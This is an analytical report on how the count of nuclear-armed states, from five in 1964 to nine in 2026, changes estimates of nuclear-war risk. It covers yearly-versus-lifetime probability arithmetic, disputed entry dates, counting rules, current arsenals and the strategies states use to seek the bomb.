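# The number of nuclear-armed states and how its changes alter estimates of nuclear risk

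## Why a risk estimate depends on the number of nuclear-armed states

A nuclear-armed state is one that analysts judge to have its own nuclear weapons, regardless of its legal status or what its government says in public. By the end of 1964, five states had tested such weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. By January 2026 there were nine nuclear-armed states, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

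The number of nuclear-armed states affects estimates of the chance of nuclear war because a war could start in any of them. Each has leaders who might order an attack, officers who might misread a warning, and its own disputes. Each new nuclear-armed state could also come into conflict with any that armed before it, so the number of possible pairs rose from 10 to 36 as the number of states rose from five to nine. A 1964 estimate that assumed five states would be out of date now, and one that assumes nine may also become outdated.

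The number of nuclear-armed states has grown recently while the number of warheads has fallen. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, the physicist Tegmark (2015) puts the peak number of warheads at around 63,000 in the mid-1980s. Kristensen and Korda estimate 12,187 for January 2026. Fewer warheads do not necessarily mean less danger. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, holds that nuclear risks are rising, according to AFP's June 2026 news report *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*.

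### Deterrence

The usual reason for expecting nuclear-armed states not to attack one another is deterrence, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, explains as dissuading bad behaviour with the threat of significant punishment. *Understanding Deterrence*, a chapter on deterrence in US defence policy, also lists deterrence by denial, in which the attacker holds back because the attack would probably fail. Nuclear-armed states rely mostly on the threat of punishment to deter one another, since no state can reliably stop a large missile attack.

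When deterrence works, it works between particular governments. One side has to make a threat, the other has to believe it, and both have to read each other correctly in a crisis. A new nuclear-armed state adds relationships in which all of this has to go right.

A new nuclear arsenal does not necessarily raise the chance of war. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, notes that deterrence depends on the risk that any nuclear use might escalate into a holocaust. A measure that made nuclear war less terrible could therefore make it more likely. By the same reasoning, a new arsenal might deter an attack, or it might give a worried neighbour a reason to strike early. A risk estimate should therefore include the number of nuclear-armed states, but it must also justify whether a change in that number raises or lowers the risk.

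### From a yearly chance to a chance over decades

A probability of nuclear war is meaningful only over a stated period. For this reason, the engineer Hellman uses a probability per year in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*.

A yearly chance of this kind is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. For a ten-year-old refrigerator that still runs, it is the chance of a breakdown this year. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial on the statistics of survival data, distinguishes the hazard from the survival probability, which is the chance of reaching some later date without the event. Most people who ask about nuclear war want to know the survival probability over a lifetime or a century, but analysts usually give a hazard rate, which then has to be converted.

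The conversion takes three steps. Let p be the chance of nuclear war in a single year. The chance of getting through that year without one is 1 − p. If the years are independent of each other, the chance of getting through T of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. Whatever is left over is the chance P of at least one nuclear war:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with a 1% yearly chance over 100 years, without claiming that 1% is correct. The chance that the event never happens is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 0.366, so the chance that it happens at least once is 63.4%. They also describe two shortcuts that people take instead. Adding up the yearly chances gives 100%, which is too high, and would give 110% over 110 years. Averaging them gives 1%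 for the whole century, which is far too low.

Under this formula, small yearly risks become much larger over long periods. Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1% a year, within a factor of three, and calculates the chance of one occurring during a child's life expectancy of 85 years. That chance is 25% if the yearly risk is a third of a percent, more than 50% if it is 1%, and 92% if it is 3%. Bunn (2026) makes the same point in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, where a yearly risk of one in a thousand becomes 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

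### What the formula takes for granted

All of these results use the same p in every year. A process is stationary if its statistical properties stay the same over time, and non-stationary if they change. Throwing the same die every morning is a stationary process, while the yearly number of crashes on a road where traffic grows each year is non-stationary.

Tetlock and colleagues say that their 63.4% is the right answer for a stationary series, meaning one in which the yearly chance stays the same. Scouras writes that even a very low "nondecreasing" annual likelihood leads to near certainty of catastrophe over enough years, and the claim would be false without the word "nondecreasing". Suppose the yearly chance were 1% this year and halved every year after. The total chance of nuclear war would then stay just under 2%, however long one waited. Nobody expects the risk to fall that fast, but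 the example shows that the long-run result depends heavily on the assumption that the rate does not fall.

When p changes, each year needs its own value:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T)

If the annual rate is 1% for the first fifty years of a century and 2% for the next fifty, P is 78%. If the rate instead falls to 0.5% for the second fifty years, P is 53%. An analyst who assumed a constant 1% would have estimated 63% in both cases.

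A constant rate works well enough if it is a good average for the years being forecast. A steady 1.5% a year for a century also gives 78%, almost exactly the same as fifty years at 1% and fifty at 2%. The forecast can be wrong when the average comes from a different period. *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolates from typical estimates of 0.25% to 2.5% a year to a 20% to 80% chance of nuclear war this century. The arithmetic is roughly right, since the formula gives 17% and 85% for the some 75 years left. But the result assumes that whatever produces the yearly chance today will continue at the same strength until 2100.

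Hellman also openly assumes a constant rate of risk for the future, because nobody can say when the next month like the worst one of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis will come. He thinks that month probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in the sixty-six years after 1955, though it took up only 0.13% of the time. The rate in that month would have been at least 75 times the average.

This defence seems fair for crises, but it is weaker for the number of nuclear-armed states. That number seldom changes, often after years of visible effort, and analysts can look it up for any past year with only a few disputes. It rose from three to nine over the sixty-six years Hellman considers. His estimate also depends on it indirectly. To argue that 0.1% a year is too low, he starts from the one crisis on the scale of 1962 in those sixty-six years and projects fifteen in a thousand years, at least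 one of which would probably end in nuclear war. That projection holds only if crises keep occurring at the same rate, and the rate might be different in a world with more or fewer nuclear-armed states.

Some evidence supports a constant rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests a stationary model against the record of large wars from 1823 to 2003. Ten or more large wars began in the very violent period between 1914 and 1939, and five or fewer began during the "long peace" between 1940 and 2003. Most of the war histories that the model generates at random contain a peace at least as long and as quiet, so the apparent change could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the result means that the chance of a war as deadly as the Second World War has stayed at about 43% per century.

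This is a good reason not to infer from a run of quiet decades that the risk is falling, but a much weaker reason to believe that it has stayed the same. Large wars are so rare that a constant rate and a drifting one may fit a record of this length about equally well, and the record for nuclear war is thinner still. If the yearly chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% throughout Hellman's sixty-six years, the chance of seeing none would have been 94%. At 1% it would have been 52%, and at 10% about one in a thousand. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against 10% but hardly separates 0.1% from 1%. It cannot show whether the rate moved a little when a sixth or a ninth state acquired nuclear weapons, so answering that question requires looking at the causes of the risk.

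Flood engineers have faced a similar difficulty. They traditionally plan for events such as the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and assume that this chance is fixed. In *Hazard function theory for nonstationary natural hazards*, Read and Vogel (2016) cite growing evidence that this assumption no longer holds for many natural hazards, and they use hazard functions, which let the rate vary with time. Unlike analysts of nuclear risk, flood engineers have long records of river levels from which to estimate a trend.

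### What can move the yearly chance

A change in the number of nuclear-armed states, in the relations between them, or in their weapons and procedures can alter p.

The number of nuclear-armed states matters to a risk estimate much as the number of power plants matters to an accident rate. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of incidents and accidents at nuclear power plants, compares the number of events in each year from 1970 to 2014 with the number of plants operating that year. Without knowing the number of plants, a reader could not tell whether a fall in accidents meant safer plants or fewer of them. The study finds that the rate of events fell for a time but showed no statistically significant fall after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. It also finds that the running total of events has climbed steadily since about 1990, when the number of plants levelled off.

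The study treats accidents at separate plants as independent. This assumption is sensible for reactors but not for nuclear-armed states, which watch, threaten and arm against each other. A tenth state would therefore add its own risk and also change the risk from the other nine.

Relations between nuclear-armed states can change the risk while the number of states stays the same, and can even lower it while the number grows. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets a symbolic Doomsday Clock to show how near it believes the world is to catastrophe. Scouras recounts that the clock stood at two minutes to midnight in 1953, after American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests, and at seventeen minutes in 1991, after the two countries signed an arms treaty and took many weapons off high alert. There were more nuclear-armed states in 1991 than in 1953. The clock has no defined scale and did not reflect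 the Cuban missile crisis, but Scouras grants that it seems to have followed the broad political trends. Relations have since worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Bunn writes that almost all dialogue between the two countries has been cut off.

Weapons and procedures can change nuclear risk even if no new state arms itself. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads sit on ballistic missiles at high alert, which leaves leaders little time to find out that a warning was false. They also report that many nuclear command systems now use artificial intelligence, though so far, it seems, mainly for supporting tasks such as maintenance and training.

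This report is mainly about the number of nuclear-armed states. It also covers weapons, procedures and relations between states where they interact with that number, as they often do. For example, a state that acquires a bomb changes its neighbours' plans, and its first arsenal may be small, vulnerable and under untested controls.

In a 2005 survey by the office of US senator Richard Lugar, which Scouras discusses, 79 respondents gave probabilities ranging from 0 to 100% for a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. With opinion that scattered, the difference between nine states and ten is probably trivial for estimating the level of risk. But many practical questions are about change, such as whether the next thirty years will be more dangerous than the last thirty, or what it would be worth to prevent one more state from arming. Two analysts who disagree tenfold about p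 can still agree that it would rise by a quarter if a tenth state armed, but only if their models let the number of states vary.

### Measured and predicted inputs

The number of nuclear-armed states can enter a risk estimate as a measured input, which is a value established for a stated date, such as the nine states of January 2026. It can also be a predicted input, which is an estimate for a future date.

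The current count of nine nuclear-armed states is measured, but it is still open to doubt. Kristensen and Korda warn that their figures are estimates with some uncertainties, and the nine include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, because analysts judge that it does. Evidence about the present can settle these doubts, but not how many nuclear-armed states there will be in 2050.

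Estimating future nuclear risk requires predicting how many states will have nuclear weapons. *Forecasting data and methods*, part of a forecasting textbook, gives the general rule that a forecaster who explains an outcome by its causes must know or forecast the future values of those causes. The textbook counts this as one reason to extrapolate from the outcome's own past instead. That is nearly impossible for nuclear war because there are no past cases to extrapolate from. Nuclear-armed states have fought each other, as India and Pakistan did in 1999, but none has ever used a nuclear weapon against another.

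The distinction also helps in judging old estimates. *Forecasting with regression*, from the same textbook, separates *ex ante* forecasts, which use only what the forecaster knew at the time, from *ex post* forecasts, which use the inputs' actual later values. Suppose an analyst in 1964 had projected the risk to the end of the century, assuming five nuclear-armed states throughout. Rerunning the model with the true numbers would show how much of the error came from the count and how much from the rest of the model.

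Bunn's slides contain both kinds of input. One slide puts the current number of nuclear-armed states at nine. Another gives his guess that the wars of 2025 and 2026 have made it more likely that Iran will have nuclear weapons in ten years. If, hypothetically, Iran had a 20% chance of arming by 2036 and no other state's status could change, today's count would still be nine. The expected number in 2036 would be 9.2, although the actual number would be either nine or ten.

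## How five nuclear-armed states became nine

The first five states became nuclear-armed on dates that are easy to identify. The United States exploded a nuclear device in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, the United Kingdom on 3 October 1952, France on 13 February 1960 and China on 16 October 1964. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea came later, and their dates depend on what counts as becoming nuclear-armed. For India, the possible dates are about 25 years apart. South Africa also acquired nuclear weapons and later gave them up, so the number has fallen as well as risen.

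### What counts as entering

A state traditionally counts as nuclear-armed from its first nuclear test. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a “Nuclear Weapon State”?*, defends this marker because a test is a public show of power, a large explosion leaves little room for political spin, and international law uses the same marker. The first five states all tested before they put weapons into service, so their test dates are close to when they first had a usable bomb.

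Hymans concedes that a test is only a sign of what a state can do and intends to do. A state might explode the one device it has, or it might build a bomb without testing it. The United States had never tested the design of the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, although it had tested a different design three weeks earlier.

Some analysts therefore count a state as nuclear-armed earlier, once it has a "significant quantity" of fissile material, meaning enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium. This test is more cautious, because a state with the material might finish a bomb before inspectors could raise the alarm. But it also counts states that have no nuclear weapons, such as Japan. An appendix to the SIPRI chapter by Kristensen and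 Korda lists 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium in Japan, all under IAEA inspection, and 0.04 tonnes in North Korea.

A third approach is to weigh all the evidence and judge whether a state has weapons. Most current counts, including SIPRI's, use this approach. It fits the question best, but it relies on the analyst's judgement. In the codebook for their data on nuclear proliferation, Jo and Gartzke warn that secrecy makes it controversial to say which states have nuclear weapons.

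### Four disputed dates

Analysts commonly date Israel's first, undeclared nuclear weapons to around 1967. Kristensen and Korda give a first-test year for every other nuclear-armed state but leave Israel's blank.

Israel may still have conducted a test. On 22 September 1979, an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light far to the south of Africa, like that produced by a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A White House panel of scientists concluded in 1980 that the flash probably had another cause, but many specialists have since attributed it to an Israeli test. *The Puzzle of Nuclear Status* (Hamidi 2025) calls the Israeli test "alleged" in one passage and treats it as a fact in another. Proof would give Israel a first-test date but would hardly affect a count based on possession, since Israel had probably had weapons for about twelve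 years by 1979.

India exploded a device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, a term then used for blasts meant to help with large construction projects. Hymans puts its force at perhaps 2 to 4 kilotons, or 2,000 to 4,000 tons of TNT. He reports that Indian scientists thought another test was necessary before weapons could enter service. Hamidi cites the scholar Itty Abraham, who counts India as nuclear-armed from about 1986, when he thinks it became able to use nuclear weapons in a war. India tested again in May 1998 and this time openly declared itself a nuclear power. Hymans writes that it still needed at least another year of work before it could credibly claim to have a force it could use in an emergency.

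A historian could therefore defend 1974, 1986, 1998 or 1999. Abraham's date seems the most useful for a risk estimate. India had just used up its experimental device in 1974, so it could hardly have fought a nuclear war then, and by 1998 it had probably been able to fight one for years.

Pakistan first tested on 28 May 1998, seventeen days after India's first test of that month. No state could build a nuclear device from nothing in seventeen days, so Pakistan must have had the capability before then. American law at the time allowed most aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. President George H. W. Bush declined to certify this in October 1990, and the aid stopped. 1990 is therefore a reasonable date for Pakistan's entry, although it rests on another government's judgement and the real date may be a few years earlier.

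American intelligence analysts judged that North Korea had nuclear weapons years before its first test, and they were probably wrong. Hymans recounts that in November 1993 they estimated a better than even chance that the country already had one or two weapons, based on the plutonium it was thought to have separated. By 2002 the CIA had dropped the hedge and told Congress that North Korea had one weapon and possibly two. North Korea's foreign minister announced in February 2005 that the country had made nuclear weapons, and the first test followed on 9 October 2006.

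North Korea's 2006 test produced an explosion of probably less than one kiloton, surely far below what the government had intended. Hymans concludes that North Korea was still not a nuclear-armed state in 2006, and that American policy under two presidents had rested on a gross overestimate. His standard is strict, because even a weak nuclear explosion is more than most states could manage. Many chronologies use 2006 as the entry date. North Korea has now tested six times, so only its date of entry is in dispute.

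### States that gave up their weapons

South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and had a usable one by 1982. Its government decided in 1989 to dismantle them, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the programme only in March 1993, after South Africa had already entered and left the count of nuclear-armed states. No other state has built its own nuclear weapons and then given up all of them.

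Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine never built nuclear weapons, but when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, part of its arsenal was on their territory, including more than a thousand warheads each in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. Moscow kept the codes and the command system needed to launch the missiles. Ukraine took over the administration of the forces on its soil and claimed ownership of the warheads, but it still could not have fired the missiles without Moscow. Some analysts thought that Ukraine, which had a large missile industry, could have set up its own launch control given time.

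In May 1992 Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons, and by the end of 1996 the last Soviet warheads on their territory had gone to Russia.

Some lists name the three former Soviet republics as former nuclear powers because they had nuclear weapons on their soil and some claim to them. Most scholars seem to prefer lists that leave them out and count only states that could have used the weapons, which fits a definition based on a state's own weapons. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* finds that some thirty-one countries have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, seventeen have launched one and ten have acquired deliverable weapons. Today's nine and South Africa account for all ten, so the count excludes the three republics. A review by McDonnell likewise names South Africa, India, Israel, Pakistan and North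 Korea as the states that developed nuclear weapons outside the treaty.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine matter for estimates of risk even though the usual count omits them. Their governments had some physical hold on nuclear weapons at times between 1991 and 1996, and a warhead in a disputed depot can be stolen or seized even if the local government cannot launch it.

### The count under three rules

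The table below counts nuclear-armed states under three rules. The first-test rule counts every state that has carried out an acknowledged nuclear test. The possession rule counts states that, on today's evidence, had usable weapons of their own at the time. It includes Israel from 1967, South Africa from 1982 until 1991, India from 1986, Pakistan from 1990 and North Korea from 2006. The declaration rule counts states whose governments had publicly said they had nuclear weapons. Russia replaces the Soviet Union under all three.

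| Date | First test | Judged possession | Public declaration | States on which the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 5 | 5 | 5 | None |
| End of 1980 | 6 | 6 | 5 | India, Israel |
| End of 1991 | 6 | 8 | 5 | India, Israel, Pakistan |
| End of 2000 | 7 | 8 | 7 | Israel |
| End of 2007 | 8 | 9 | 8 | Israel |
| January 2026 | 8 | 9 | 8 | Israel |

Two of the rules give a total of six states for 1980, but one includes India and the other includes Israel. This difference can't be seen from the totals alone. India had tested a device but had no usable weapons, while Israel had weapons but no acknowledged test.

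The two counts differ most at the end of 1991, when the total is five states under the declaration rule and eight under the possession rule. Five states form 10 pairs and eight form 28, so using the possession rule nearly triples the number of relationships a risk model has to cover. Adding Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would bring the total to eleven states and 55 pairs.

Between 1980 and 1991 the possession count rose higher than either of those rows shows. If Pakistan had a usable weapon by 1990 and South Africa had not yet finished dismantling its own, there were briefly nine nuclear-armed states around 1990, as many as in 2026. The number then fell to eight and stayed there until North Korea's first test. On this reading, the number has hardly changed since about 1990, although North Korea has replaced South Africa, and "from five to nine" gives the correct end points but suggests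 a slow climb that continued into the 2000s.

The first-test rule counts every state that has ever tested, so its total can never fall, and it leaves out South Africa, which had no acknowledged test. The declaration rule dates the entry of both India and Pakistan to May 1998. A risk model that used it would show a sudden jump in that month, although both states had probably been able to use nuclear weapons for years.

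Several entries in the possession column are open to challenge. South Africa assembled its first device in 1979, and counting from then would raise the 1980 figure to seven. Anyone who accepts Hymans's view of the 2006 test would lower the 2007 figure to eight. If the CIA had been right about North Korea, the 2000 figure would be nine.

Declarations are also a poor guide because a state can call itself nuclear without having nuclear weapons. Hamidi, who uses Iran as an example, distinguishes nuclear capability (what a state physically has) from nuclear status (whether others recognise it as a nuclear state). Iran's president Mahmoud Ahmadinejad declared in 2006 and again in 2010 that his country was a nuclear state, but he meant that it could enrich uranium, and it had no nuclear weapons. A count of declarations has to exclude claims like his and include North Korea's of 2005, which requires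 some judgement about capability.

Possession is the best of the three rules for estimating the risk of nuclear war, because a state needs weapons to use them. But it is an imperfect guide to deterrence. Hymans describes a Cold War view that a state that has not tested a bomb might as well not have one, because deterrence works only on an adversary who knows about it. South Africa's secret arsenal could have caused an accident or been used in a war, but it could deter only governments that suspected it existed.

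### The treaty's five and the states that host weapons

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, there have always been five nuclear-weapon states. Article IX, which Hymans quotes, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device" before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so, and Russia later took the Soviet Union's place.

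Because the cut-off date is in the past, no new test can add a state to the category, and a state that disarms stays in it. If the United Kingdom scrapped its last warhead, it would still meet the definition because it exploded a device before 1967. Only an amendment to the treaty could change the number, so the legal count doesn't show how many states have nuclear weapons now.

Of the other four nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, but governments still disagree about whether the withdrawal was valid. Politicians have sometimes seemed to recognize these states as nuclear powers. Hamidi argues that a 2008 agreement on civil nuclear cooperation with the United States made India's status less contentious. Mishra (2020), in *Toward a Nuclear Recognition Threshold*, asks whether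 Donald Trump's willingness to meet Kim Jong-un amounted to de facto recognition of North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state. Neither episode changed which countries legally count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty.

The terms are easy to confuse because many writers, including Hymans and Mishra, use "nuclear weapon state" for any state that has nuclear weapons. A sentence about "the five nuclear weapon states" can therefore be legally correct but misstate how many states have them.

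States that host another country's nuclear weapons are not in the count either. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 100 to 120 American bombs are at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly the United Kingdom. Some host countries would deliver these bombs with their own aircraft in a war, but the bombs stay in American custody until then. The United Kingdom is counted only because it has its own warheads.

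Belarus may have become a host again. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, claimed in December 2024 that the country held dozens of Russian nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda found extensive construction at a likely depot but, as of January 2026, no conclusive public evidence that warheads had arrived. Counting Belarus and the five hosts without weapons of their own would raise the total from nine to fifteen. It would also mix governments that can decide to start a nuclear war with governments that would need another country's permission.

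### The count in 2026

Kristensen and Korda count nine nuclear-armed states as of January 2026. They estimate that Russia has 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, the United Kingdom 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. About 9,745 of these 12,187 warheads are in military stockpiles, where armed forces could use them, some after preparation. The other 2,442 are retired and waiting for dismantlement. The total fell by 54 during 2025 as Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads, while military stockpiles grew by about 130.

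The four states that raised the count from five to nine hold about 510 warheads between them, roughly 4% of the global total. Their entry therefore added little to the number of warheads, but it added 26 of the 36 possible pairs of nuclear-armed states.

SIPRI's estimates rest mainly on what Kristensen and Korda can learn about each state's missiles, aircraft and submarines, and on how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium each has probably produced. They estimate, for example, that North Korea had enough material for at least 90 warheads and had assembled about 60. They also use official figures, but fewer are available than before. The United Kingdom announced in 2021 that it would stop publishing the size of its stockpile, and the end of New START cut off the data that Russia and the United States had exchanged under it.

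The sizes of even the largest arsenals are uncertain. An American commander told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had approximately 4,600 warheads in its stockpile, while Kristensen and Korda think it had about 4,400. They also revise earlier figures as new information comes in, and such revisions accounted for most of the increase in their estimate for Russia during 2025. A difference between two editions of the yearbook may therefore reflect better information rather than a change in the number of weapons.

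These uncertainties affect the number of warheads far more than the number of states. North Korea counts as one nuclear-armed state whether it has 60 warheads or 90, and an error of 200 warheads in the estimate of Russia's stockpile would leave the count at nine. The count would be wrong only if another state had undetected weapons or one of the nine had none.

As of 1 December 2026, no tenth state was known to have nuclear weapons. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026), a report from that day on a treaty conference in New York, refers to "nine known nuclear-armed powers" and names the same states as SIPRI.

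The most serious doubt about the count concerns Iran. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, by Levite and Dalton, quotes former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz calling Iran a threshold state, meaning one that could build a nuclear weapon fairly quickly but may not have done so. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked them again in early 2026. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), by mid-November 2026 Iran had still not let inspectors return to the sites bombed in June 2025 or enter an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared in 2025. None of this is evidence that Iran has a weapon, and given what is known, it is right to leave Iran out of the count. But the lack of evidence is a weaker reason to do so than it was when the IAEA could visit the sites.

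## How states acquire nuclear weapons, and how attempts end

Most states that have looked into nuclear weapons have never built them. An MIT News article on the political scientist Vipin Narang's work reports that at least 29 countries made some effort, 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded. Bleek also finds 10 successes, but his figures for the first two stages differ slightly, probably because secrecy makes early work hard to classify. The number of nuclear-armed states therefore depends on how often attempts fail as well as on how many governments want a bomb.

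### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is usually getting the fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium at its core. Levite and Dalton explain that neither exists in nature in usable form, so a state has to produce the material in specialised plants. The IAEA's benchmark for a first weapon is 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. A laboratory can make tiny amounts, but a weapons programme needs production on a nearly industrial scale, which takes years and is very expensive.

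Making fissile material is also hard to hide because it produces detectable emissions or needs large, visible facilities, while the final work on a weapon can take place in small laboratories (Allison and Herzog, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025). Inspectors and intelligence agencies therefore mostly watch the material. The IAEA has little choice, because its routine mandate covers nuclear material but not warhead design, missiles or military planning. Only the UN Security Council can give it wider powers in a particular case.

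Analysts often describe how close a state is to a bomb by its breakout time, usually the time it would need to produce enough material for one weapon. The state would also need a working device, a missile or aircraft to carry it, and forces trained to look after it. Levite and Dalton note that one state may have nearly weapons-grade material but lag behind on the warhead, while another has the opposite problem. Two states with the same breakout time can therefore need very different amounts of time to build a weapon they could use.

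### Four strategies

Most research on proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, asks why governments want the bomb. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, asks how they try to get it and distinguishes four strategies: sprinting, hedging, sheltered pursuit and hiding. His 2022 book, *Seeking the Bomb*, predicts which strategy a state will choose from its answers to a series of questions. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book, sets them out in order:

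1. Does the state face an acute security threat? If not, it develops nuclear technology and keeps its options open, which Narang calls technical hedging.
2. If it does, has a great power formally guaranteed its security? A state with a guarantee prepares for the day the guarantee fails. This is insurance hedging.
3. If it has no guarantee, do its politicians broadly agree on building a bomb? If not, it waits close to the decision, which is hard hedging.
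4. If they agree, could other states stop it by force or sanctions? If not, it sprints.
5. If they could, does a major power have a reason to tolerate the programme? A state with such a protector pursues the bomb under its shelter, and a state without one hides.

Sprinting means building a bomb as fast as possible, without slowing down to avoid detection. It requires a large scientific and industrial base and enough strength to withstand attack or sanctions. Very little can stop a state that sprints, as China did. Levite and Dalton recount that American officials debated in the 1950s and 1960s whether to prevent China from getting the bomb, but they reached no conclusion and China tested in 1964. Switzer (2024), in another review titled *Seeking The Bomb*, observes that only major powers can sprint and that all of them already have nuclear weapons. The next nuclear-armed state therefore probably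 won't be able to sprint as the first five did, although a rich country such as Japan or Germany might be able to if its alliance with the United States ended.

A hedger develops the means to build a bomb but puts off the decision. Japan is Narang's main example of insurance hedging. It has an advanced civil nuclear industry, which Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, called a "latent deterrent". Narang finds that Japanese leaders have hinted at acquiring nuclear weapons whenever their security seemed to worsen, and that the United States has responded each time by reaffirming its guarantee of nuclear protection. Hedging requires technical skill and, for a country in Japan's position, an ally that will respond to hints. The ally's guarantee usually keeps an insurance hedger from going further, so losing it is the main danger. Brazil, a technical hedger, had no pressing threat. Sweden,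 a hard hedger during the Cold War, had a threat and no formal guarantee, but its politicians could not agree that a bomb would make the country safer.

In sheltered pursuit, a state builds a bomb while a major power holds back from stopping it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States put Pakistan's help against the Soviet forces ahead of its concerns about Pakistan's nuclear programme. Such shelter can end when the major power no longer has a reason to provide it. The United States cut off most aid to Pakistan about twenty months after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, probably too late to prevent a usable weapon. Israel benefited similarly from American tolerance, and North Korea from China's. Switzer argues that the United States and China could have stopped all three programmes and chose not to.

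Hiding means building a bomb in secret and hoping to finish before anyone intervenes. It requires concealment, a small or well-disguised source of fissile material and some luck. Discovery usually ends the attempt. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor of North Korean design in Syria, which Narang believes was within weeks of completion. According to Switzer, South Africa is the only one of ten hiders that succeeded. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that it was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert and pressed it to stop. South Africa called off the test but went on to build six bombs.

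All six of the states that MIT News lists as sprinters got nuclear weapons, as did all three sheltered states, but only one of the ten hiders did, for a total of 10 successes in 19 attempts. The choice of strategy was probably less decisive than these figures make it look. Analysts assign the labels in hindsight, and a state counts as a sprinter partly because nobody could stop it, so the sprinters' perfect record is close to true by definition. States also change strategy during a long programme. India is listed as a sprinter, yet it took at least twelve years to get from its 1974 test to a usable weapon.

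MIT News reports that Narang's model classifies more than 85% of past cases correctly, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because he developed it from many of the same cases. Switzer also objects to the question about formal guarantees, because a threatened government cares whether it can trust its protector, not whether the two have signed a treaty. This is a good objection in 2026, when several American allies still have their treaties but have less confidence in them.

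Artificial intelligence (AI) could make a secret nuclear programme easier to hide by replacing some of the expertise it needs, or harder to hide by helping analysts search satellite images and trade data. Allison and Herzog model this with an index for concealment, starting at 20, and another for detection, starting at 50. Concealment grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, while detection improves in occasional steps. The gap between them determines the chance of detection, which never falls below 10%. Allison and Herzog assume 0.05 secret attempts a year worldwide, based on about ten technically advanced states with a 0.5% yearly chance each. Over ten years, the model gives a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt if AI progress is slow, and 33% if the relevant capabilities double every seven months. If easier concealment also leads more states to try, raising the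 rate of attempts up to fourfold, the 33% becomes 76%. Large, early investments in detection reduce the risk almost to zero when AI progress is slow, but only from 76% to 59% in the worst case. These figures are for undetected attempts, not finished weapons, and Allison and Herzog don't offer them as predictions. They chose several of the parameters for plausibility rather than from precedent, and those choices largely determine the results. If easier concealment doesn't lead more states to try, the assumed rate of attempts and the 10% floor limit the expected number of undetected attempts to 0.45 in ten years, and the scenario with fast AI progress already gives 0.40.

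### Foreign help and inheritance

Foreign help can shorten any of these routes, especially if it provides a way to make fissile material. The Soviet Union gave China technical aid in the 1950s before withdrawing it, and France helped Israel build its reactor at Dimona. Later, a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Each foreign supplier and shipment also adds a chance of exposure. Allison and Herzog note that the discovery of the Khan network and of Libya's programme led to better ways of tracing secret purchases through trade and shipping records.

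A state can also inherit nuclear weapons, as Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine did in a limited sense when the Soviet Union broke up. Such a state avoids the usual bottleneck of obtaining fissile material, because the warheads already contain it. But it must still gain control of the warheads, which none of the three fully did. Ukraine agreed to give them up in connection with the 1994 Budapest memorandum, whose security assurances did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine.

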